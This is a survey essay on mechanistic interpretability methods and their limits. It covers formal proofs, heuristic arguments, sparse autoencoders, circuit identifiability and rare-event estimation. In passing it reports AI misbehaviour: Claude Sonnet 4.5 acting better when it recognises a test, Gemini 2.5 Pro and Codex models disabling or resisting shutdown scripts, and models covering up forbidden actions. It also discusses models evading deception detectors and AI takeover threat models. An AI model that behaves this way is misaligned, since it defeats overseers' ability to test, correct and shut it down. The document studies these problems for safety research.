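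Researchers have begun to use these tools on circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a proposed circuit and the full network the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that their outputs stay close throughout a region around each test input. The method starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. On four small image tasks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits from a standard sampling-based search stayed close to the network's output throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. Each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the standard search.

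The same paper shows why "smallest circuit" needs a precise definition. Suppose a circuit combines three signals, x₂, x₁ and another copy of x₁, using XOR, which cancels identical pairs. Removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output unchanged, even though each signal seems necessary because removing it alone changes the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method never leaves such a removable group in the circuit.

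Proofs cannot yet cover a whole large language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved bounds on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders depart from the parts of GPT-2 they stand in for when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. They had to treat each layer separately, using sample activations to choose the region to cover, because the verifiers could not carry useful bounds through the entire model. The bounds were larger in later layers. This was not only a weakness of the verifier, because searches for inputs that widen the gap also found larger gaps there. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind reduced its proven bound by about 90%.

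*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 together to check whether the model's next token stays the same within a tiny region. However, the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. The evidence for this factor is that the researchers found no false certificates in 450 test cases. The certificates therefore rest partly on sampling and are not strict proofs.

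### Proof against heuristic argument

ARC funded Gross and colleagues' project but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC argues that a proof must allow for every way parts of a network might interact, even when the interactions are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. This often means proving that something has no hidden pattern, which is notoriously difficult. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we expect a tenth of them to be 0, but mathematicians considered a proof out of reach when ARC wrote about it in 2024.

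The same difficulty affects ordinary circuit explanations. In an image classifier, one neuron that detects curves may feed a later neuron that also detects curves. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, we must show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In a heuristic argument, we assume there is no such neuron until someone points one out.

ARC also produced a heuristic estimate for the Max-of-4 model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and ARC reports that the results are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven bounds. This is evidence that most of the looseness in the bounds came from worst-case assumptions. Because the model is small, anyone can run it on every input to check the estimate, which is impossible with a large model.

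An invented example shows the weakness of each approach. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained errors each add or subtract 0.01. In the worst case they subtract 1 in total, so a proof cannot guarantee the right answer. In a heuristic argument that treats the signs as independent coin flips, the total is typically around 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of losing the lead is about three in ten million. But if some shared cause makes all 100 errors negative on a particular kind of input, the model will fail on every input of that kind, and the heuristic calculation will give no sign that its estimate is wrong.

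Unlike a valid proof, which no later discovery can overturn, a heuristic estimate can change when a new argument is found. ARC still compares a heuristic estimator to a proof verifier, because both take a formal statement or expression together with arguments about it.

Proofs and heuristic arguments have different weaknesses as measures of understanding. In ARC's surprise accounting, the surprise of an explanation corresponds to a proof's length, and the surprise that remains after the explanation corresponds to the looseness of the proof's bound. ARC can add these two amounts of surprise to get a single score, but only after choosing background assumptions. Compact proofs avoid that choice, but provide no rule for deciding how much extra length a tighter bound is worth. Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for typical cases might solve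 the problem of accumulating errors.

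## Understanding judged by its use

Many explanations of neural networks are too incomplete to support a proof or an accurate estimate, but they still help engineers find and fix problems. Pragmatists measure understanding by how much it helps in this way. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team, which once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, has turned to narrower problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI.

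Progress towards complete explanations had disappointed the team. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, in which models reason at length and act in complex environments. The team thinks a network has some clear structure that determines the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve its performance. Researchers have had some success explaining the clear structure but little with the rules of thumb. The team wants more researchers to work on problems where partial understanding is enough, though it does not want reverse-engineering to stop.

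Its main example comes from tests run before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts that suggested a test with those on prompts that suggested a real user. The difference was a direction in activation space that meant roughly "this is a test". When the team subtracted this direction and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

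Researchers could learn that the 0% was misleading without knowing how Sonnet recognises a test. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, so the 8% is not the true rate either. The subtracted direction might also have included other concepts that made the model behave worse. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but says researchers must check for it.

### Proxy tasks

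The team recommends that every project include a proxy task, which has an objective result on today's models and is chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a goal that nobody can test yet. They warn that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy will learn its quirks instead of solving the underlying problem.

| Long-term goal | Proxy task | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
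| Find the hidden goals of a deceptive model | Recover a goal that other researchers trained into a model | The investigators had the training documents, and a few of these were obviously suspicious |
| Detect strategic lying | Score well on a benchmark of lies | The detector may notice only open admissions, such as "I should lie now" |
| Tell misalignment from confusion | Explain why a model disabled a shutdown script | Another model may do the same thing for a different reason |

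In the shutdown case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it could not tell whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They stopped without examining activations, because they advise trying the simplest method first. Their explanation may not extend to other models, since Palisade Research, which studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instruction.

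A proxy task can also be a prediction that follows from an explanation, as when Gao and colleagues predicted that their sparse model would fail on long nested lists. The DeepMind team would still ask why the result matters, because it argues that facts about a model very unlike future systems are seldom useful in themselves and mostly show whether a method works.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this standard selects for work that beats competing methods, whether or not it produces understanding, because interpretability methods need extra resources but must compete with black-box methods that do not. A comment under DeepMind's post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and might have abandoned them if they had needed an application within ten years. DeepMind's researchers accept that undirected work may produce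 the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it, and they suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of exploration has led to anything testable.

### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

The team adopted proxy tasks after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into readable features. The team had at first measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder at one layer of a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing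 power.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind then tried a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few readable features to avoid this and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

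The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts also contained harmful text, for example in a request to rewrite it in capital letters.

| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts |
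| Probe on one autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| Probe on about 20 features | Worked on familiar kinds of prompt, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Feature probe after further training of the autoencoder on chat data | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations | Significantly worse than the ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar prompts |

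The last result suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent, so choosing better features from its list would not have fully solved the problem. Its features did help the researchers find and remove irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as ending in a bracket. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods gave similar results in searches for such accidental patterns. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simple alternatives in difficult conditions.

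Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the probing experiment tested. Marks argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that depends on few concepts need not generalise better than one that depends on many. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the misleading ones. For example, if a classifier guesses people's professions partly from their gender, someone who can identify the gender features can remove them without collecting examples in which gender and profession vary separately. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task, which made the task weaker evidence for interpretability.

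Smith and colleagues based their decision on more than one experiment. Other groups had reported that autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering them, and the successes were mostly in narrow or artificial settings. The DeepMind team therefore gave autoencoder research a lower priority, while acknowledging that it is extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones. Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

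Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found a somewhat similar pattern for ordinary neurons. The neurons they chose as detectors generally recognised harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models.

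### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic was slower to give up complete explanation as its main aim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the goal as a highly precise equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team historically worked towards that goal through reverse-engineering. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to describe models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

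Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly.

Another reason is the need to investigate real misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and which details of its situation influenced its decision. Lindsey adds that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so the team wants to predict such effects.

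These problems give Anthropic a stronger reason to look inside models than DeepMind's shutdown case, which needed only the model's written reasoning. But they do not require a complete account of the network.

### The case for describing models from the top down

DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from complete reverse-engineering because of their results and the urgency of other work. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the goal itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that scientists rarely explain a complex system by tracing all its parts. Meteorologists, for example, forecast weather from quantities such as pressure and temperature, without following individual molecules. They add that a large model contains too much information to compress into an account a person could grasp without losing important details. They therefore favour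 starting from patterns of activation across many neurons, and asking what these patterns represent and how changing them affects behaviour.

The "this is a test" direction in Sonnet 4.5 shows what this approach can achieve, since it was found without identifying a circuit and autoencoders did not improve on it. The weather comparison is less helpful for rare failures. Physicists can explain why pressure and temperature summarise a gas well, and roughly when they stop doing so, but nobody has a comparable theory for language models. A summary built from a model's ordinary behaviour could leave out a backdoor that affects one input in a billion. Some high-level descriptions also come from studying the parts, as the rotation account of modular addition did.

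### One layer of defence

Nanda makes a more limited claim about the case that worries safety researchers most, a model that deliberately hides its aims. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), he is optimistic that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, but says that "failure to do so tells us little". He does not expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He still supports interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and thinks its value for systems that come before superintelligence would justify the investment.

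Finding no signs of deception in a model's internals is weak evidence that the model is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a search finds signs of deception in 40% of deceptive models and in no honest ones. A positive finding would prove that a model is deceptive, but finding nothing would only lower the probability of deception from 10% to about 6%.

The value of an extra layer of defence depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models. If the two methods fail independently, adding the search reduces the share missed to 6%. But if the search misses every model that the tests miss, the share stays at 10%. The DeepMind team hopes that evidence from a model's internals will be at least partly independent of evidence from its behaviour, but nobody can measure this well without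 a collection of naturally deceptive models.

### The defence of ambition

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two explanations of a model, for example that it is honest and that it is waiting for an opportunity, can predict the same behaviour in every available test. Knowing the mechanism could show which is correct. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from a few printed values. He also expects that knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to remain useful when models change than a collection of successful tricks is.

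Ambitious research can still get feedback. Gao points to circuits that have become simpler and more faithful. In a reply to Bushnaq, he also proposed judging autoencoders by how much training computation a model effectively loses when their reconstructions replace its activations, and by whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to activate. These measures can show that an explanation is becoming more complete, but not how complete it must be to reveal deception. Uncertainty about that threshold led DeepMind to proxy tasks.

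Defenders of ambitious interpretability can also blame the tools for past disappointments. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, the failures of autoencoders are weak evidence that people cannot understand the networks. He reports that ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, with no change in its size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The improved network is the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands, although it classifies images and does not plan or hold conversations.

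### Christiano's case for a backup plan

Paul Christiano defends ambitious work but does not dispute that pragmatic work is useful. In *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return to the organisation in August 2026, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

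Christiano thinks the main lines of current research could all fail together. Attempts to shape how models generalise may fail because very capable models learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however carefully developers arrange the details. Monitoring will stop working when people cannot recognise a malicious action even after someone points it out. Better detection, including most present-day interpretability, may reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix. Current methods would then only delay the problem, probably by months or years. He expects this period to be chaotic, with too little human attention for a large new research programme, so he wants some people to begin one now.

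Christiano doubts that we would learn much by waiting to see how the methods fail. In his view, a model that hacks into a company's systems to earn reward differs mainly in scale from one that tries to take over a government. ARC's plan is to explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict when it will stop behaving well, and then train it on a better objective. He considers ambitious interpretability a similar bet but less likely to succeed, and he thinks ARC's own attempt is more likely to fail than succeed.

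Christiano acknowledges a serious argument against this choice. Existing methods may be good enough in principle, but developers may apply them too carelessly to prevent a takeover. In that case, more work on ordinary tools would do more good than a new theory. He recommends putting only a small share of effort into fundamentally new methods, and thinks most alignment research should build scientific understanding. His disagreement with DeepMind is therefore partly about how to divide the work, and their positions are compatible on that point.

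### What success on today's tasks can predict

The two sides also disagree about evidence, though both expect the first dangerous systems to resemble current models. The DeepMind team thinks they will probably look similar to today's language models, and Christiano expects the remaining changes to be smaller than those of the past ten years. But a tool that works on current models might fail on their successors. A proxy task is like a sample in that researchers test a tool where they can check the answer, then rely on it where they cannot.

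A model's written reasoning can become less useful for understanding it. Such reasoning was enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in 2025, but by the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both reporting that the written reasoning of their newest models revealed less. Pragmatists can reply that researchers noticed the change and began to develop other monitors, as the pragmatic approach recommends. That reply is convincing when a tool deteriorates gradually and visibly, but less so when a model learns to keep its written reasoning harmless while pursuing something else.

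Marks argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. This is plausible for audits, where one correct clue can start an investigation. Christiano is interested in a more demanding use, in which developers train a model against what an explanation reveals. If they penalise a model whenever a crude deception detector fires, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving in ways the detector misses. A detector that performed well in occasional audits could therefore become useless once developers used it in training, and its success in the audits would not have revealed this.

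Researchers can make proxy tasks more like the cases they fear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that researchers study a model without reading its outputs, which only a weaker model may read. This imitates investigating an AI more capable than its investigators. Success on such a task would be better evidence than success on an ordinary proxy task, but the model under study would have no reason to hide anything unless researchers had trained it to.

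## Are circuit findings themselves statistical estimates?

To learn how a network works, circuit researchers usually run it on a limited set of inputs, score its parts and keep the highest-scoring parts as the circuit. Other inputs, or another way of scoring, might have produced a different circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that circuits, features and other explanations are therefore statistical estimates. On this view, researchers should test an explanation against stated alternatives and report its uncertainty, as they would when estimating how often a model fails.

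### Dead salmon and random networks

The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity at some places in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places contain only noise, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about 500 will pass.

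A network with random weights is equivalent to the salmon. It has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in it is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects such false positives from saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction.

The comparison also shows how much of a finding comes from training. In one experiment, linear probes used the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the probes on the trained model were not significantly better at any layer. If b out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if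 none of them scores as well as the trained one.

Some findings pass this test. Probes can predict the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations that its name produces in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The model's word representations accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

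Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which words activated each feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks. Scores were close to chance only in a control where a word got a new random representation each time it appeared.

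Most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. But in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The autoencoders may well have found learned features, but the usual score could not show this, so a good description of a feature is weak evidence that the network learned it.

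### Two circuits that pass the same test

Random networks are no help when several explanations of a trained network fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to explanations. Researchers first choose a set of questions about the network, such as what it outputs when they ablate a given part. They also choose which explanations to allow and a measure D of how far apart two answers are. The error of an explanation e is then

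E[D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)],

where q is drawn from the chosen questions. The explanation is identifiable if only one of the allowed candidates has the lowest error. Faithfulness scores and probe accuracy are special cases of this measure.

The paper's example has only two internal units, A and B. Each copies the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose a researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero.

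| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network on every input, so more data would not help the researcher choose between them. Preferring small circuits would make things worse, because it would exclude the circuit with both units and leave the other two tied. Setting A or B to 1 when X is 0 settles the question, because only the circuit with both units passes this test. The completeness score that Arora and colleagues use would also reveal the problem, because ablating A alone leaves the output unchanged.

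The right interventions are obvious here, but in a large network, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Researchers have ablated parts of language models that seemed important and found that other parts compensated, which they call the hydra effect.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. Each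 circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways to build XOR out of simpler gates and searching for neurons that could implement them. They found 159 mappings between the algorithms' steps and the network's neurons that passed every swap required by the causal abstraction test, including some for each algorithm.

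Among networks with any circuit explanations, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations. The networks also had far more capacity than one logic gate requires, and training them on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model performs many tasks, so it might have less spare capacity for each. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had spare capacity, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

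### How much circuits change with data and method

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can measure how much the results of a circuit search vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used a popular family of automatic methods that estimate each connection's effect on the answer for each input, average the effects across inputs and keep the most important connections.

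A connection's effect varies a lot from one input to another. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often close to half the average. With the fast approximation that researchers commonly use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

To find out how this affects circuits, the researchers used the bootstrap, drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats, to make 100 new datasets. They ran the search on each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap across all models and tasks was 0.56, which means two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

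Changes to the method could matter more. In one task, Llama had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. Five versions of the search each produced a circuit that disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs. The researchers compared these with a 28-connection circuit that had almost the same error. The overlaps they report imply that one of the five had 16 connections, all of them in the larger circuit. The search that produced this smaller circuit differed only in replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages. Another of the five had ten connections, and only three were in the larger circuit.

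This is good evidence that quick automatic searches are unstable, but weaker evidence about circuits that researchers have tested carefully. Many of the circuits in the study were poor, and those from the bootstrap disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Méloux and colleagues note that instability does not prove that a circuit is unidentifiable, since more data or better approximations might make the results more stable. A circuit could also have a stable core even if its minor connections vary. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets.

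Scores for circuits worked out by hand also depend on how the circuits are tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined one of the best-studied circuits in a language model. GPT-2 uses it to work out that "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should end with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced the activations of attention heads outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, which fits the discoverers' description of the circuit better, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Other reasonable choices gave scores below 0%.

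Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. The real scores varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

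### Mapping any algorithm onto a network

Causal abstraction is a stricter test, but it requires a mapping that specifies which aspect of the activations corresponds to each step of the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any mapping is allowed and certain conditions hold, a network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for that task. Passing the test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

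The most important conditions are that each layer's activations differ for every input, and that some setting of those activations leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then perform the algorithm's computation itself, by recovering the input from the activations, computing the algorithm's next step and setting new activations that produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used a name-completion task like the one above and an algorithm that first identifies the order of the names. With neural networks as the mappings, the most flexible type they tried, Pythia models with random weights passed 100% of the test swaps, although they could not do the task. The theorem does not guarantee that a mapping can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. In a simpler task, one of three algorithms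 passed only about half the swaps under every type of mapping. The researchers attribute this to the mappings still not being flexible enough.

### Different circuits for different questions

One reply is that several explanations can be true together, because they describe a network at different levels or answer different questions. In a clear example, Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information that matters only because it shows each character's position.

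Setting this connection to zero destroys the positional information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. It doesn't count when the test is to replace its activation with one from another text, because the positions are the same in every text and the replacement changes nothing. Which result is right depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. Once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search, three automatic methods all recovered it perfectly.

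This reply accounts for some of the variation between circuits, but not for the XOR results, where Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the level of description fixed. They accept that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. In the two-unit example, "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true. But it would be wrong to conclude that A is the only mechanism, and an engineer who removed A to stop an unwanted behaviour would find that the behaviour continued. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

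### Interventions and restricted mappings

Defenders of circuits also point out that interventions test more than correlations do. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but an intervention can show that the network uses it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to separate the claims that each kind of study can justify. The two-unit example supports this reply. More generally, if some explanation fits the network perfectly, adding interventions can rule out other explanations that also fit perfectly but cannot add any.

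Interventions do not always narrow the possible explanations to one. Both XOR algorithms passed every swap, and so did the random Pythia models under flexible mappings. Predictions about unfamiliar inputs can provide further evidence. For example, Gao and colleagues made a successful prediction about long nested lists based on a detail of the mechanism that many rival explanations would not have shared.

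A third reply is that causal abstraction becomes informative again if researchers restrict the mappings. In support of this, Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, while the most flexible mappings scored about the same on that model and a random network. Linear mappings may also be adequate, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

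The restriction still assumes that networks store information linearly, so a linear search could miss a variable that a model stores in some other way. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for such representations in neural networks strong. Restricting the mappings also does not ensure a unique answer, since all 159 XOR mappings assigned the algorithm's steps to particular groups of neurons.

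Some mechanistic explanations do not depend on sampled inputs. Nanda and colleagues checked part of their explanation of modular addition directly against the weights, and the proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every list of numbers their models could take as input. Such results have no sampling error, although two different explanations could still yield equally good proofs. The circuits found in language models are mostly estimates, and their reliability depends on which inputs, ablations and rival explanations the researchers tried.

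## Can reading the weights beat running the model? Results on average and rare outputs

Researchers have begun to compare mechanistic estimates with sampling using the same amount of computation for each, since the computation used for a mechanistic estimate could instead be used to run the model more times. Estimates from the weights have been clearly more accurate on wide, shallow networks with random weights. Sampling has been more accurate on deep, narrow ones, and improved forms of sampling have also been more accurate on small trained language models.

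### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton compared four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input token independently from a simple distribution, such as English words weighted by frequency. The rare event was the model scoring a chosen target token above all other possible next tokens. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated the probability as zero.

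Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which draws promising inputs more often and then corrects for having done so.

- The gradient method calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score on average, and draws the most helpful tokens more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss combinations. For example, a model might favour the target only when the last two tokens match.
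- The random-walk method starts from one input and changes one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, that makes it spend more time on inputs where the target scores highly. It can therefore find combinations of tokens.

The other two methods ran the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolated from its activations or scores.

- The Gaussian method records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap closes.
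- Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target. It assumes that the two parts are independent, so it can combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other.

Suppose the target wins when the two parts add up to more than 10, and three runs give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 3). None of these pairs adds up to more than 10, but the 6 from the first run and the 5 from the second make 11. This is the only one of the nine possible combinations that exceeds 10, so the estimated probability is 1/9. Similarly, 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register an event that happens once in a billion inputs.

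Wu and Hilton graded each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4. Both importance sampling methods did better than the decomposition, which did better than the Gaussian method, which barely improved on making the same guess for every target. Of the two importance sampling methods, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

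The methods closest to ordinary sampling therefore performed best. But the comparison did not cleanly separate running a model from reading its weights. The importance sampling methods used gradients, which depend on the weights, and the decomposition generalised from sampled activations, which ARC's working rule for mechanistic estimates forbids.

Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which searching for failing inputs would not work. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. If a model computes it, nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to one particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. Someone who knows what the model computes can treat the output as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. The researchers also remain interested in extrapolation because it needs no examples of failure, so it might provide a new way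 to make failures rarer. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later reported weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero. The decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, and because language models' activations include extreme values. The paper instead estimates the probability in stages, much as Eshra and colleagues do for very long replies.

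### Wide networks with random weights

Mechanistic estimates have succeeded most clearly on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with random weights and independent standard normal inputs. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, using cumulant propagation, which passes means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer.

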